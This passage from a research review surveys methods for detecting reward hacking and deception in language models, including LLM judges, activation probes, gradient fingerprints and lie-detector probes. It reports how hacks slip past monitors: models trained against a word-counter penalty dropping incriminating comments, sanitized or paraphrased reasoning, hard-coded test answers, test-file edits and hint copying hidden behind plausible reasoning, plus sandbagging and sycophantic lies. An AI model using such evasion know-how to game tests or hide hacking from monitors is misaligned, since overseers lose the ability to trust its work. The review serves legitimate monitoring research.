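Each change to the transcripts made the judge miss about another fifth of all hacks at a 5% false positive rate. Sanitizing also deleted the prompt excerpt that asked for a hack, so the agents' own wording explains only part of the loss from sanitizing. Rewriting reduced detection most for exploits that resemble legitimate work, such as an overly simple algorithm that happens to pass. The loss also varied by agent. On stripped transcripts, the judge's AUROC was 0.95 for GPT-5.4's hacks and 0.88 for Gemini 3.1 Pro's.

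Bercovich and colleagues altered only the hacks, so the honest sessions kept their commentary and averaged a suspicion score of 0.18 in all three comparisons. Removing that commentary might have raised or lowered their scores, so 0.44 is not a clean estimate of how well the judge can detect hacks from commands alone.

Some of the encoder's fall to 0.621 may occur because its training data contained nothing like a transcript without reasoning. Retraining removes this problem, and the retrained encoder's score of 0.763 shows that commands and their output contain some evidence of hacking. But it catches fewer than a quarter of hacks at a 5% false positive rate, and Belenky and colleagues call the signal in the commands weak. The judge's score of 0.917 on stripped transcripts suggests that a stronger detector could find more evidence in them, although the two scores come from different test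 sets.

Removing the reasoning still leaves some telltale words in the commands. The hacks the retrained encoder caught often contained commands that searched for files with "check" or "verify" in their names, or looked for "secret" inside a program. The ones it missed mostly contained ordinary commands for listing and reading files. An agent that inspects the checker may be about to exploit it, but an honest agent might inspect it to understand the task. The detector could be responding to the file names, to the inspection or to the exploit that follows.

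Belenky and colleagues also measured which actions mattered to the original encoder. They deleted one action i at a time from a session τ and computed

Δ_i = w · z(τ) − w · z(τ without action i)

where z is the encoder's vector and w contains the weights of the final classifier. In hacks, 54% of the total change came from the first fifth of the session. Agents typically examined the checker there and exploited it later, so the encoder appears to rely heavily on preparation. Deleting single actions cannot show how several actions work together, however.

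Combining the encoders would add little. On 500 test sessions with 167 hacks, the original encoder caught 143 and the retrained one 74. The retrained encoder found only 7 hacks that the original had missed, and it raised 43 false alarms that the original had not.

### The encoder and adversarial talk

The test set of Belenky and colleagues also includes 248 sessions in which the prompt asked for a hack but the dataset records none. They contain much of the vocabulary of hacking, so they are a natural test for false alarms. The encoder's AUROC was 0.9467 against all 467 sessions without a hack and 0.9650 against the 219 ordinary honest ones. Since the hacks were the same in both comparisons, its AUROC against the other 248 must be

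(467 × 0.9467 − 219 × 0.9650) / 248 ≈ 0.93

The encoder therefore does much more than detect adversarial talk. But it could be recognizing the style of the sanitized prose, which appears only in the hacks.

The encoder did better than the judge on the 442 sessions that both scored, which exclude those 248. When Belenky and colleagues reran the judge on these sessions, it had an AUROC of 0.951 and a TPR of 0.71 at 5% FPR. The encoder had an AUROC of 0.965 and a TPR of 0.91 at the same FPR.

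The paper argues that the encoder and the judge use the same signal. As evidence, it reports rerunning the judge after deleting the actions that mattered most to the encoder. Deleting two such actions lowered the judge's AUROC to 0.930, compared with 0.949 after deleting two random ones, but deleting five of either kind gave the same AUROC. This is modest evidence for a shared signal, and that signal could still consist of incriminating words that both detectors use.

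### Paraphrase and formatting

Paraphrasing changes the wording of the agent's reasoning but keeps its content. Belenky and colleagues had Claude Haiku, a small language model, rewrite the adversarial-sounding reasoning in 30 hacks that the encoder had caught, using neutral technical language and leaving the commands unchanged. The encoder still caught 23 of the 30, but the average probability it assigned to a hack fell from 0.89 to 0.62.

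The fall shows that the encoder relies partly on incriminating language. The 23 hacks it still caught suggest that it also uses something else, though with only 30 examples, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate runs from about 59% to 88%. The experiment also has no paraphrased honest sessions. A language model had already rewritten all the hacks in the training data, so a second rewriting may have preserved a style that the encoder associates with hacks. If it did, the encoder would flag rewritten honest sessions too.

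The encoder's input uses formatting markers to separate actions and to identify each one as a command or an observation. Belenky and colleagues removed the markers, shuffled them or made them all alike, and the AUROC never fell by more than 0.005, so the encoder clearly does not depend on them. But its low score without reasoning shows that a detector can be insensitive to formatting and still depend on a particular kind of text.

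### Stated reasoning as evidence of intent

Relying on an agent's reasoning can be legitimate. An agent might open a test file to learn the required output format or to copy the answers, and the command is the same in both cases. If the agent writes that it will copy the answers, that is much stronger evidence of what it is doing than a word that merely occurs more often in hacks. Belenky and colleagues also point out that a monitor normally has access to the reasoning in deployment. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) cites work in which monitors that read the reasoning outperformed monitors that saw only the outcome.

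This defence works only if the detector responds to what the reasoning means. Such a detector should flag "I will overwrite the checker" but not "I could overwrite the checker, but that would not solve the task". A detector that only counts words would give the two sentences similar scores. Ustaomeroglu and Qu's monitor wrongly flagged six responses of the second kind. A high score on ordinary transcripts can't show whether a detector makes this distinction, because agents that discuss an exploit at length usually go on to use it.

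Agents also don't always state their intentions. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) trained models on flawed rewards and had other models monitor their reasoning. Most of the monitors' worst failures were missed hacks, in which the reasoning looked consistent with the intended task. A stronger monitor helps little if the reasoning doesn't mention the hack. Replacing GPT-4.1 mini with the stronger GPT-5.6 Luna improved two measures of monitoring by only 0.09 and 0.12 on average, out of a maximum of 1.

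Whether reliance on reasoning counts as a shortcut depends on what the detector is for. An intention monitor should react to a stated plan to cheat, even if the agent never carries it out. An exploit detector should catch a hard-coded table whether or not the agent explains it. Jiang and colleagues' labels reflect this second goal, since they come from the final files. Belenky and colleagues' labels also record whether the agent hacked, so the encoder's dependence on reasoning is a weakness by that standard. Other detectors, such as the best judge in Quan and colleagues' benchmark, depend less on reasoning.

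## Do activation probes detect more than the text already shows?

A high probe score shows little on its own, because activations encode the words the model reads or writes. With fixed weights, the same prompt and answer produce practically the same activations. When Jiang and colleagues ran their model's stored attempts back through it, the MultiMax probe gave exactly the same scores as during generation.

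A model computes its activations from the text, so they can't contain information about an attempt that is missing from the full text, including the prompt and any hidden reasoning. This is the data-processing inequality, I(label; activations) ≤ I(label; text), where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. But activations can make information easier to extract. For example, a program's code determines whether it solves the task in general, but a word counter can't work that out. A language model might, and a probe could then read the result from its activations. To find out whether this happens, researchers compare probes with simpler detectors that receive the same text.

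### A probe that a string match could replace

In one small experiment, a researcher used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small language model, to evaluate arithmetic expressions. The researcher planted a bug in the grader so that it also accepted the result of treating every minus sign as a plus. For 40 − 12 + 5, it accepted 57 as well as the correct answer, 33. The model never found this exploit by itself, so the researcher printed the wrong value in the prompt as a previous attempt's answer and added an example that copied it. The researcher also used longer expressions, which made honest arithmetic harder. Within about five training steps, the model was copying the printed value every time, and its true accuracy had fallen from 0.64 to 0.

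The researcher then trained linear probes to separate hacked from honest answers, keeping the prompts in the training and test data separate.

| Detector | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Probe on the average activation over the answer | 0.998 |
| Probe on the first few tokens of the answer | 0.996 |
| Probe on the last token of the prompt | 0.565 |
| Size of the answer | 0.98 |
| Probability the model assigned to its own output | 0.91 |

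Checking whether the answer matched the value in the prompt was 100% accurate. The size of the answer alone was nearly enough to classify the examples, because turning minus signs into plus signs makes the result larger. A probe trained on shuffled labels scored 0.54, so the real probe had not simply memorized its examples. It could still have learned any of these visible cues.

A hacked answer is only a few tokens long, so its first few tokens already contain the copied number. The probe's score of 0.996 on those tokens therefore doesn't show that it can detect copying before the copied number appears in the text. Before the model wrote anything, the probe was close to chance. The researcher concluded that the model settles on copying only as it generates the answer. The result fits that conclusion, but a linear probe at one position in one training run could easily miss an earlier signal.

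The researcher also tried to produce a hack that was harder to spot. The grader now required at least four lines of working but did not check them, so the model could have invented the steps and then copied the printed value. It never learned to do this. Its hack rate reached 0.06 once and was otherwise zero, while its true accuracy rose from 0.78 to 0.91. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that the model sometimes tries, and the researcher argues that models rarely try the hacks for which a probe would be most useful. The experiment used one tiny model and one run per setting, so it gives a reason to expect many obvious hacks but does not show that disguised ones are rare in general.

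### Word counts and code features on programming tasks

Jiang and colleagues compared their probes with stronger text-based detectors on a much larger dataset. One was the TF-IDF word counter, and another was a logistic regression on 22 simple features of the final files. Fifteen features describe changes to the test file, such as the number of cases removed. The other seven describe the solution, including how many of the visible inputs and outputs appear in it as fixed values and whether the program reads its input. For the second-largest-number task, the count of fixed values would include both visible answers, 7 and 2, in a hard-coded table.

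| Detector | AUROC, all problems | AUROC, test file editable | AUROC, test file locked | TPR at 5% FPR, all problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word counter | 0.953 | 0.946 | 0.967 | 0.883 |
| 22 code features | 0.985 | 0.991 | 0.973 | 0.936 |
| MultiMax probe | 0.987 | 0.981 | 0.997 | 0.988 |
| Three activation detectors plus the code features | 0.997 | 0.996 | 0.999 | 0.999 |

The probe clearly beats the word counter, but its overall lead over the code features is only 0.002 (95% confidence interval −0.005 to 0.009). The features do better than the probe when the test file is editable and worse when it is locked. The labels may have favoured the features in the editable condition, because the AI judge that labelled the attempts also saw a structural comparison of the test files.

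The probe's advantage over the code features is larger when one threshold must work for every problem. At a 1% false positive rate, the probe catches 92% of hacks and the code features catch 75%. This is probably because AUROC here compares only attempts at the same problem, so it is not lowered when a detector's scores run higher on some problems than on others. On editable problems alone, however, the features catch 93% of hacks at the same false positive rate and the probe catches 71%.

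Combining activation probes with code features works better than using either alone. In cross-validation on the training problems, two probes together scored 0.986, the code features scored 0.987, and all of them together scored 0.997. The activations therefore carry information that the 22 features don't capture. That information may only be vocabulary, which the features don't measure. Adding word counts to the features would test this.

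The probes had no such advantage on a second model. When Jiang and colleagues repeated the experiment with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and an editable test file, the code features scored 0.995. The best single activation probe scored 0.939, about the same as checking whether the test file had changed (0.942). Combining the code features with activation detectors lowered the score to 0.987. Nearly all of Llama's hacks were test edits, which are easy to find by comparing the test file with the original.

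Jiang and colleagues also had Qwen3-8B reread the finished files and trained detectors on the resulting activations. These detectors scored 0.998, while the MultiMax probe, which used activations from when the model was writing, scored 0.987. This suggests that the detectors mostly use the model's ability to understand code, which may include recognizing an exploit. If they depended on traces of the decision to cheat, the probe using activations from writing should have scored higher.

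Activations are also available before the files are finished. Halfway through the final turn, the MultiMax probe had an AUROC of 0.917. After a tenth of the turn, it scored 0.887 when the test file was editable and 0.623 when it was locked. The context still includes the model's earlier turns, so some of this early performance may come from code the model has already written. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that activations add little accuracy in the locked condition, where most hard-coding is detectable from the text. They recommend using activations mainly for monitoring unfinished work and for training.

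### Hacks without the telltale words

Training a model against a word counter produced a useful set of hacks in unfamiliar wording. Jiang and colleagues continued training Qwen3-8B in the locked condition with the reward

R − λψ

where R is 1 if the attempt passes the visible tests and 0 otherwise, ψ is a detector's score between 0 and 1, and λ was 10. With the word counter supplying ψ, the model learned to leave out the comments that gave its hacks away. Between steps 121 and 240, hacks made up 46% of the training attempts that passed. The word counter's AUROC on passing attempts had fallen from 0.96 to 0.14, so it was now ranking most hacks below honest work.

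An activation probe not used in this training still flagged 96% of the hacks, so it was not relying on the comments. But the seven solution features also had an AUROC of 0.96 on these attempts. Visible answers in the code remain after comments are deleted, and the probe may be responding to those same answers. The features raised more false alarms than before, flagging 17% of honest passing attempts at a threshold of 0.5. Most of the hacks came from a few training runs, so all of these figures are uncertain.

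Jiang and colleagues ran a more direct test on 3,463 passing attempts from nine training setups. They removed every attempt containing "hardcode", "expected", "sample", "example", "test case", "special case", "placeholder" or "cheat", which left 2,132 attempts, including 233 hacks. The probe's AUROC fell from 0.989 on the full set to 0.980 on the remaining attempts. A second detector translates activations into the words they make most likely, then weighs 48 of those words. Its AUROC fell from 0.990 to 0.969.

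The second result is more interesting because "hardcoded" was among the words that counted most toward a hack, even though none of the remaining attempts contained it. The activations could favor that word because the model had recognized what the code was doing. However, the detector also gives weight to "testData" and "outputs", which were not among the excluded words and may still have appeared in the code. Excluding the eight words also leaves the hard-coded answers in the code.

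For these tests, the original Qwen3-8B read code that its retrained versions had written. Because the activations came from a model that had not chosen to cheat, the detectors must have been responding to the code rather than to the writer's intentions. They also had trouble when the code looked ordinary. Of 963 hacks, 109 had escaped the detector used in their own training run, and Jiang and colleagues describe these as resembling general code. The word-based detector gave them an average score of 0.4, compared with 3.4 for the hacks that had been easier to catch and −3.3 for honest attempts.

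Hard-coding may be impossible to separate completely from the text, because the fixed answers are the exploit. A detector that responds to those answers is using relevant evidence, unlike one that responds to the word "hardcoded". It could still confuse a table of hard-coded answers with a table of constants that a legitimate program needs.

### Hacks with plausible reasoning

Activations should be most useful when the text shows little sign of a hack. In *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026) trained a model on maths problems whose prompts contained the correct answer, disguised as a problem ID. The model learned to use the ID, but its reasoning could look plausible and never mention it. By step 20, 92% of its responses were hacks. A similar disguised hack never emerged in the small arithmetic experiment.

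A string match can't distinguish hacks from honest solutions here because the hidden hint is correct, so a model that solves the problem gives the same answer as one that copies the hint. Wang and colleagues instead replaced the hint with a wrong number. They labeled the response honest if the model still reached the correct answer and a hack if it now failed. The label therefore depends on how the model used the hint rather than on how suspicious its reasoning sounds.

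Their method uses gradients. For a prompt x and a response y, the gradient is

g = ∇φ [ −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) ]

The gradient g describes how a small change to each weight in φ, a set of adapter weights in five layers of the model, would affect the probability of the response. The method uses a random projection to compress g to 1,024 numbers, then rescales the result to length 1. A clustering algorithm divides these "fingerprints" into two groups, and a language model examines 16 responses from each group to decide which group contains the hacks.

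Wang and colleagues compared the method with detectors that used activations or text embeddings, which are vectors that summarize a text. The table gives the F1 scores on the maths problems.

| Method | Step 5 | Step 10 | Step 15 | Step 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters of gradient fingerprints | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.16 |
| Clusters of activations | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.20 |
| Clusters of text embeddings | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.15 |
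| Linear classifier trained on activations | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.52 |

An LLM judge reached at most 0.43 in the early steps. All the clustering methods fail at step 20. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the algorithm, which tends to produce groups of similar size even when nearly every response is a hack.

The linear classifier is essentially a probe, yet it scored low, while the probes on hard-coded programs were near-perfect. Linear probes may work well mainly when the exploit is visible in the text. But the classifier had labelled examples and still did worse in the first three columns than unsupervised clusters of activations from the same layers. A training problem could explain that, so the result is weak evidence against probes in general.

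Wang and colleagues also checked whether surface features could explain the fingerprints' success. Hacks averaged 299 words and honest responses 288 at step 5, compared with 282 and 292 at step 10. The average numbers of characters and sentences and the overall size of the gradients were also similar. Wang and colleagues conclude that the method does more than pick up simple textual cues, but their check rules out little beyond average length, since two sets of responses can have the same average length and use quite different words. The text embeddings are a better comparison, and the fingerprints beat them by 0.17 to 0.19 in the first three columns. A text classifier trained on labelled examples might have narrowed that gap.

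### Style and substance in reward models

A similar question arises for reward models, which score answers so that another model can learn from the scores. They give some wrong answers high scores for polish or false authority. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) looked for the directions in a reward model's activations that make it prefer such answers, and tested how much of each direction was simply style.

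The study used 1,203 pairs of a good answer and a hacked one. Of these, 784 covered law, policy and compliance. GPT-5-mini created the hacked answers in those pairs by rewriting the good answer to introduce one flaw, such as an unsupported citation or a missing caveat, while keeping its length and structure. These hacked answers were only about 1% longer on average, so length gave little indication of which answer was hacked.

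The reward models compute a score w · h from the final activation h. For each kind of flaw, Liu and colleagues took the training pairs in which the reward model preferred the hacked answer. They averaged the difference in activations between the hacked and good answers, and scaled the result to length 1 to get a hacking direction v. For a single direction, their method then changes the reward model's weights to

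w_new = w − α(w · v)v

With α = 1, the reward model no longer responds to v at all.

To get a style direction s, they compared the activations of the longest quarter of good answers with those of the shortest quarter. They intended it to capture elaboration, vocabulary and confidence as well as length. Each hacking direction then splits into two parts:

v = (v · s)s + remainder

Averaged over eight reward models, v · s was 0.40. At that value, the style part accounts for only 16% of the squared length of v. Liu and colleagues removed each part separately and measured how often the reward models preferred the good answer on the kinds of flaw they had targeted:

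| Direction removed | Average change in preference for the good answer |
|---|---|
| Style only | −0.8 points |
| Remainder only | +5.3 points |
| Full hacking direction | +16.7 points |

Style alone doesn't explain why these models prefer hacked answers. But the models differ widely in ways the average doesn't show. Removing style lowered one model's result by 15.4 points and raised another's by 8.6.

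Liu and colleagues infer from the third row that the two parts interact, but parts that act independently could also produce a large gain only when both are removed. This is because the measure counts only whether the better answer scores higher, not by how much. Suppose a hacked answer leads by 1.0 point, and removing style cuts the lead by 0.4 while removing the remainder cuts it by 0.8. Neither change alone reverses the order, but together they cut the lead by 1.2, which puts the better answer ahead.

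The remainder also doesn't necessarily represent the flaw. It contains every difference between the hacked and good answers except this one measure of style, including any phrases that GPT-5-mini habitually uses. Some flaws can hardly be separated from their wording. If the hack consists of deleting caveats, the absence of words such as "may" and "unless" is part of the flaw.

### Does the model use what the probe reads?

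A probe can pick up information that is present in a model's activations but has no effect on its behaviour. To test for an effect, researchers change the activations while the model is running. For a direction v of length 1, the two usual changes are

steering: h′ = h + c·v

ablation: h′ = h − (v · h)v

Steering pushes the activation along a direction, and ablation removes the part of the activation that lies along it. If ablating a direction reduces hacking, and ablating random directions does not, the model probably uses something along that direction when it hacks. Researchers also need to check that the output remains coherent, because damage that stops the model from writing code also stops it from hacking.

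*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis et al., 2026) applied this test to a probe that distinguishes true from false statements. Gemma-2-9B-Instruct replied "True" or "False" to factual statements under an instruction to answer deceptively. The probe had an AUROC of 0.98. A sparse autoencoder approximated each activation as h ≈ Σ fᵢdᵢ, where fᵢ is the strength of feature i and dᵢ is its direction.

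Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features in two ways. The first ranking used |w · dᵢ|, which measures how strongly the probe responds to a feature. The second used the average size of the gradient of

M = logit(True) − logit(False)

with respect to fᵢ, which estimates how strongly the model's answer responds to it. A logit is the model's internal score for a possible next token. The two rankings had little in common. Of the top 100 features in each, only 12 appeared in both. Tiwari and colleagues then removed different sets of features and counted how often the answer changed:

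| Removed from the activations | Answers that changed |
|---|---|
| The whole probe direction | 18.1% |
| 16 features ranked highly in both lists | 12.1% |
| The 16 features most aligned with the probe | 6.8% |
| 16 random features | 0.7% |

The probe direction influences the model, but the features that matter most to the probe are mostly not the ones that matter most to the model. Removing 54 features that ranked highly for both changed 27% of answers. The model always gave a valid answer, so the changes were not just a result of damage. When Tiwari and colleagues' ranking also accounted for how active each feature was, removing 16 features was enough to change 17.6% of answers. Inspecting a probe's weights alone is therefore a poor way to find out what the model uses.

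Even the features with the largest effect are hard to interpret. In a test on 800 statements, removing the 16 shared features changed 90 answers, 86 of them from "True" to "False", and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. Tiwari and colleagues say the features carry a truth signal, so removing them takes away evidence for "True". The same pattern would appear if the features made the model more inclined to answer "True" regardless of whether the statement was true.

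Tiwari and colleagues also tried their method on a published reward hacking probe for Qwen3-8B, which separates correct programs from ones that hard-code the visible test answers. The method failed at the first step because the sparse autoencoder lost most of the probe's signal when it rebuilt the activations from its features. The probe's average score margin fell from 3.84 to 1.00, and the missing 74% was in the part of the activations that the autoencoder could not reproduce. Removing the 50 most important features changed 32.7% of the probe's predictions on the rebuilt activations but only 2.1% on the real ones, so they draw no conclusion about what causes hacking. Monitors that read only autoencoder features, such as Wilhelm and colleagues', could also miss signals that lie outside those features.

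The evidence is more direct for other reward hacking directions. The study that found separate directions for judging correctness, predicting the score and exploiting the difference also found that ablating them reduced hacking in models trained on flawed coding tests. The abilities these directions represent developed before sustained hacking appeared, and direct tests of those abilities predicted when hacking would begin and how severe it would be. These tests forecast hacking during training rather than detect it in a particular answer, but the model's output, still mostly honest at that stage, would not obviously reveal the same information.

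Wu and Tang used the score from their "shortcut" direction during reinforcement learning to adjust how strongly they rewarded each attempt. This doesn't test whether the model relies on the direction, because a penalty can work whenever the score correlates with hacking. For example, Jiang and colleagues used a word counter, which reads no activations, as a penalty. It cut the share of hacks among passing solutions from 85% to 5% in the first 120 steps, before the model learned to evade it.

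A direction can have a causal effect on behaviour in the setting tested without representing reward hacking. Suppose a model usually writes the comment "hard-coded outputs" before a table of answers, and writing the comment makes the table more likely to follow. Ablating a direction for the word "hard-coded" would then reduce hacking, even though the direction represents only a word. Ablating a direction for editing files could also reduce hacking if all the hacks involved editing the test file.

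The absence of a causal effect also doesn't show that a detector is superficial. A model might recognize an exploit in code it has just written without that recognition affecting what it writes next. A probe could then detect the recognition well, even though it would be useless for steering the model.

Causal tests provide better evidence about meaning when they cross exploit types. If a direction found using only test tampering also controlled hard-coding, a shared concept would be more plausible, particularly if honest edits to test files were unaffected. Ustaomeroglu and Qu's steering experiment is the closest to such a test. In that experiment, the monitor controlled the exploits it was trained on but not all hard-coding.

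## What do deception studies show about transfer between kinds of lying?

Researchers have tested transfer between kinds of lying more often than transfer between exploit types. They usually count a statement as a lie if the model believes it to be false. Most of their detectors are linear probes like those for reward hacking. Both kinds of probe can learn surface features instead of the concept, because the lies in a training set tend to differ from the honest statements in prompt, format and topic.

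### Instructions to be honest or deceptive

Many of these studies build on probes that Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, published in 2025. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes how these probes are trained. Short factual statements are inserted as the model's own replies, once after the instruction "Pretend you are an honest person making statements about the world" and once after a version that asks for a deceptive person. A logistic regression then learns to tell from the model's activations which instruction it received. Training leaves out the activations on the last five tokens of each statement, so the regression can't use whether the statement turns out to be true.

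The probes transferred well from these one-line facts to more realistic scenarios, such as a model concealing insider trading or sandbagging (deliberately underperforming) on a safety test, with AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999 according to Jayabahu. But the training label is the instruction itself, so a probe can succeed by detecting any trace that talk of deception leaves in later activations. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) cites Apollo's own paper as evidence that probes can latch onto deception-related scenarios. Natarajan and colleagues also found that a probe built this way flagged many harmless pieces of fiction.

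Transfer can look perfect when each label has its own prompt template. In *Rift*, Nyoma (2026) collected honest and false answers from a small Qwen model on 12 facts each in geography, science and history. A probe trained on one subject scored 1.000 on each of the others, in all six combinations. However, every false answer followed a role-play prompt that began "Let's play a fiction game", and every honest answer followed a short, direct question. Because the template and the label are perfectly aliased, testing on a new subject can't show which one the probe detects. The probe scored at least 0.965 at every layer, as one would expect if it used a cue that needs little processing.

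Nyoma acknowledges that the probe may have learned the template. In another experiment, a probe had a mean AUROC of 0.821 when both the model family and the way of eliciting lies changed. A single template can't easily explain that result, though the lies may still have shared a broader feature, such as the model following a request to say something false.

### True and false answers after the same prompt

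von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, separated the prompt from the label. They had three language models answer questions as 15 characters whose beliefs conflict with the facts, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician. In the first version of the test, the false answers follow the character's prompt and the true ones follow "You are a helpful assistant", so the prompt alone gives away the label. In the second version, both answers follow the character's prompt.

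In another test, every true answer breaks a formatting instruction and every false answer follows it. For example, the model must answer "What is 7+6?" in square brackets, and the probe compares "(13)" with "[11]". The table shows AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B.

| What the probe trained on | Separate prompts | Same character prompt | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo's honest and dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
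| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| Simple facts in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Simple facts, plus instructions to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The first two probes fall below chance when the prompt no longer reveals the label. The next two still work without that cue, but they fail the obedience test badly. The truth and obedience labels are exact opposites in that test, so an AUROC of 0.032 for truth is an AUROC of 0.968 for obedience.

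The last row is von Klinski and colleagues' own probe. To stop obedience from predicting truth, they included training data in which a system prompt demands the wrong answer and the reply is either true or false. They note that this makes the probe's perfect score on the obedience test unsurprising. Its score of 0.976 on the characters is better evidence, because the training data contained no characters. Even so, a probe could rely on many other cues. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on the obedience test and two similar ones, but it scored 0.171 when both answers followed the character's prompt.

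It is debatable whether a model playing a flat-earther is lying. von Klinski and colleagues count the answer as a lie because it contradicts what the default assistant would say, and because the user receives the same misinformation either way. A probe meant to detect deceptive intent could reasonably leave such answers unflagged.

### A separate probe for each kind of deception

Natarajan and colleagues kept Apollo's method but varied the instructions. They used Claude to write pairs of instructions for 16 types of deception, such as white lies, bluffing and concealment, and tested the resulting probes on ten datasets with Gemma-2-9B.

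| Probe | Mean AUROC over ten datasets |
|---|---|
| Apollo's standard instructions | 0.689 |
| The single best probe, chosen on validation data | 0.721 |
| The best type-specific probe for each dataset, chosen afterwards | 0.797 |

The last figure is an upper limit, since picking the highest of 16 noisy scores raises the average even if no probe is better suited to a dataset than the others. To check for this, Natarajan and colleagues chose the best probe on half of each dataset and tested it on the other half. It came first again in 45% of trials, compared with about 6% by chance. The differences between probes are therefore fairly stable, but one probe could consistently do best on a dataset because of the dataset's format rather than its kind of deception.

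They also generated a test set for each of the 16 types, worded differently from the training instructions. The matching probe ranked among the best three for 8 of the 16 types, compared with the 3 expected from random ranking, and it beat the standard probe for 12. This is modest support for specialised probes.

AUROC rose most, from 0.374 to 0.697, on a dataset that pressures models to contradict facts they know. One prompt casts the model as a Boeing spokesperson who must protect the company's reputation. The standard probe flagged a truthful answer about the 737 MAX, while a probe trained on instructions about overt lies did not. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the standard probe may treat telling the truth as deceptive when the role calls for a lie, which resembles the confusion of truth with obedience.

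In an analysis of 2,000 probes, the choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in AUROC and the choice of facts only 2.5%. Natarajan and colleagues conclude that the probes detect the intent to deceive rather than the content, but the design can't establish this. Each statement appears under both instructions, so its content can't predict the label. A probe that responded only to the wording of the instructions would produce the same pattern.

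More varied instructions did not produce a better general probe. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, retrained Apollo's probe on the more varied pairs. Across 31 models, the median balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on lies and on honest replies, was 0.81 for the retrained probe and 0.84 for the original. This result is compatible with the case for specialised probes, because the retrained probe was broader, not matched to a particular kind of deception.

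### When training on everything works

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B using true and false statements of five kinds: definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts about fictional worlds, and ethical claims. A probe trained on any one kind worked well on the other four. But the probes failed almost completely on sycophantic lies, scoring only about 0.55. In these lies, the model abandons its own answer to agree with the user.

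They scored about the same on a set with inverted expectations, where the prompt asks the model to pretend to be dishonest and a true statement counts as the lie because it violates the request. A perfect detector of literal truth would score 0 under this labelling, so a low score there is not a clear failure. The sycophancy result is more troubling because those answers contradict what the model said without pressure.

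A probe trained on all the kinds of lies together did well on all of them. Ying and colleagues infer that a general truth direction exists and that training on a single kind fails to find it. The same result could also occur without a general direction. Suppose one kind of lie changes only the first entry of an activation, and another kind changes only the second. A probe trained on either kind is useless on the other, but a probe that adds the two entries detects both. That probe would still miss a third kind of lie that changes only the third entry.

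Ying and colleagues partly answer this objection. They removed the general direction from the activations, trained another probe on what was left, and repeated the process. The first five directions, all perpendicular to one another, worked across the different kinds of lie. In the two-entry example, no direction would work for both kinds after the first removal. But if each kind of lie changed several entries of its own, a probe could form several such sums.

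They also explain which probes transfer. The usual measure of similarity between two probes is the cosine of the angle between their weight vectors, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Ying and colleagues weight it by Σ, the covariance of the test activations:

similarity = (w_A · Σw_B) / √((w_A · Σw_A)(w_B · Σw_B))

For example, w_A = (1, 1) and w_B = (1, −1) are perpendicular. But if the two entries of the activation are uncorrelated and have variances of 9 and 1, the weighted similarity is (9 − 1) / (9 + 1) = 0.8, because both probes depend mostly on the first entry. The weighted measure explained 98% of the variation in transfer between datasets, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. However, it can't predict performance on an unseen kind of lie, because w_B comes from a probe trained on labelled examples of that kind.

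### Training on varied styles

Some transfer failures come from narrow wording in the training data. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) tested probes trained on Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. The probes had AUROCs of at least 0.998 on clean data, but their performance collapsed when the style of the text changed. After Kumar added examples in several styles to the training data, AUROCs rose to between 0.979 and 0.983 on styles absent from that data.

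If all the training examples have one style, a probe can rely on features that change with style without lowering its training score. Varying the style of both honest and deceptive examples makes those features unreliable, so training shifts the probe toward others. The repaired probes worked on new styles, so they had not simply memorized the added ones. Kumar also ruled out the simpler explanation that the probes measured the model's uncertainty about its next token. Removing the part of the probes' scores that could be predicted from this uncertainty changed the AUROC by at most 0.004.

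Training on varied styles addresses changes in wording, a narrower problem than new kinds of lying. Kumar separately found that probes failed to transfer between domains of deception, and that a poor choice of layer did not explain this. The style experiment gives no reason to expect that varied wording alone would fix the transfer failure.

### Lies without an instruction to lie

Researchers often produce lies by instructing a model to lie, whereas a deployed model would usually lie without being asked. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) tested detectors on both kinds of lies, using Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. The detectors' AUROC was 0.90 to 1.00 on instructed lies but only 0.53 to 0.72 on spontaneous ones.

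A combined score can hide this gap. Only 122 of the 2,928 deceptive replies in the larger model's test set were spontaneous. A detector with an AUROC of 1.00 on instructed lies and 0.53 on spontaneous ones would still score about 0.98 overall.

*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) found better transfer between instructed and spontaneous lies in Llama 3.1 70B. The spontaneous lies came from scenarios that gave the model an incentive to deceive but no instruction to do so. A probe trained on instructed lies reached an AUROC of 0.918 on spontaneous ones, and a probe trained on spontaneous lies reached 0.999 on instructed ones. The 0.918 figure is a best case from the most successful choice of token positions.

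The labels may help explain the difference. In the instructed data, the instruction determines the label, whereas an AI judge labelled each spontaneous reply by its content. Luikham suggests that these noisier labels may have made the probe rely less on features specific to one setting.

The directions for instructed and spontaneous deception had a cosine similarity of about 0.5, compared with 0.011 expected by chance, so they partly overlap. Finer distinctions did not transfer. A probe trained to distinguish fabrication, omission and honesty in instructed replies correctly classified only 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of spontaneous omissions.

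### Fine-tuned lie detectors

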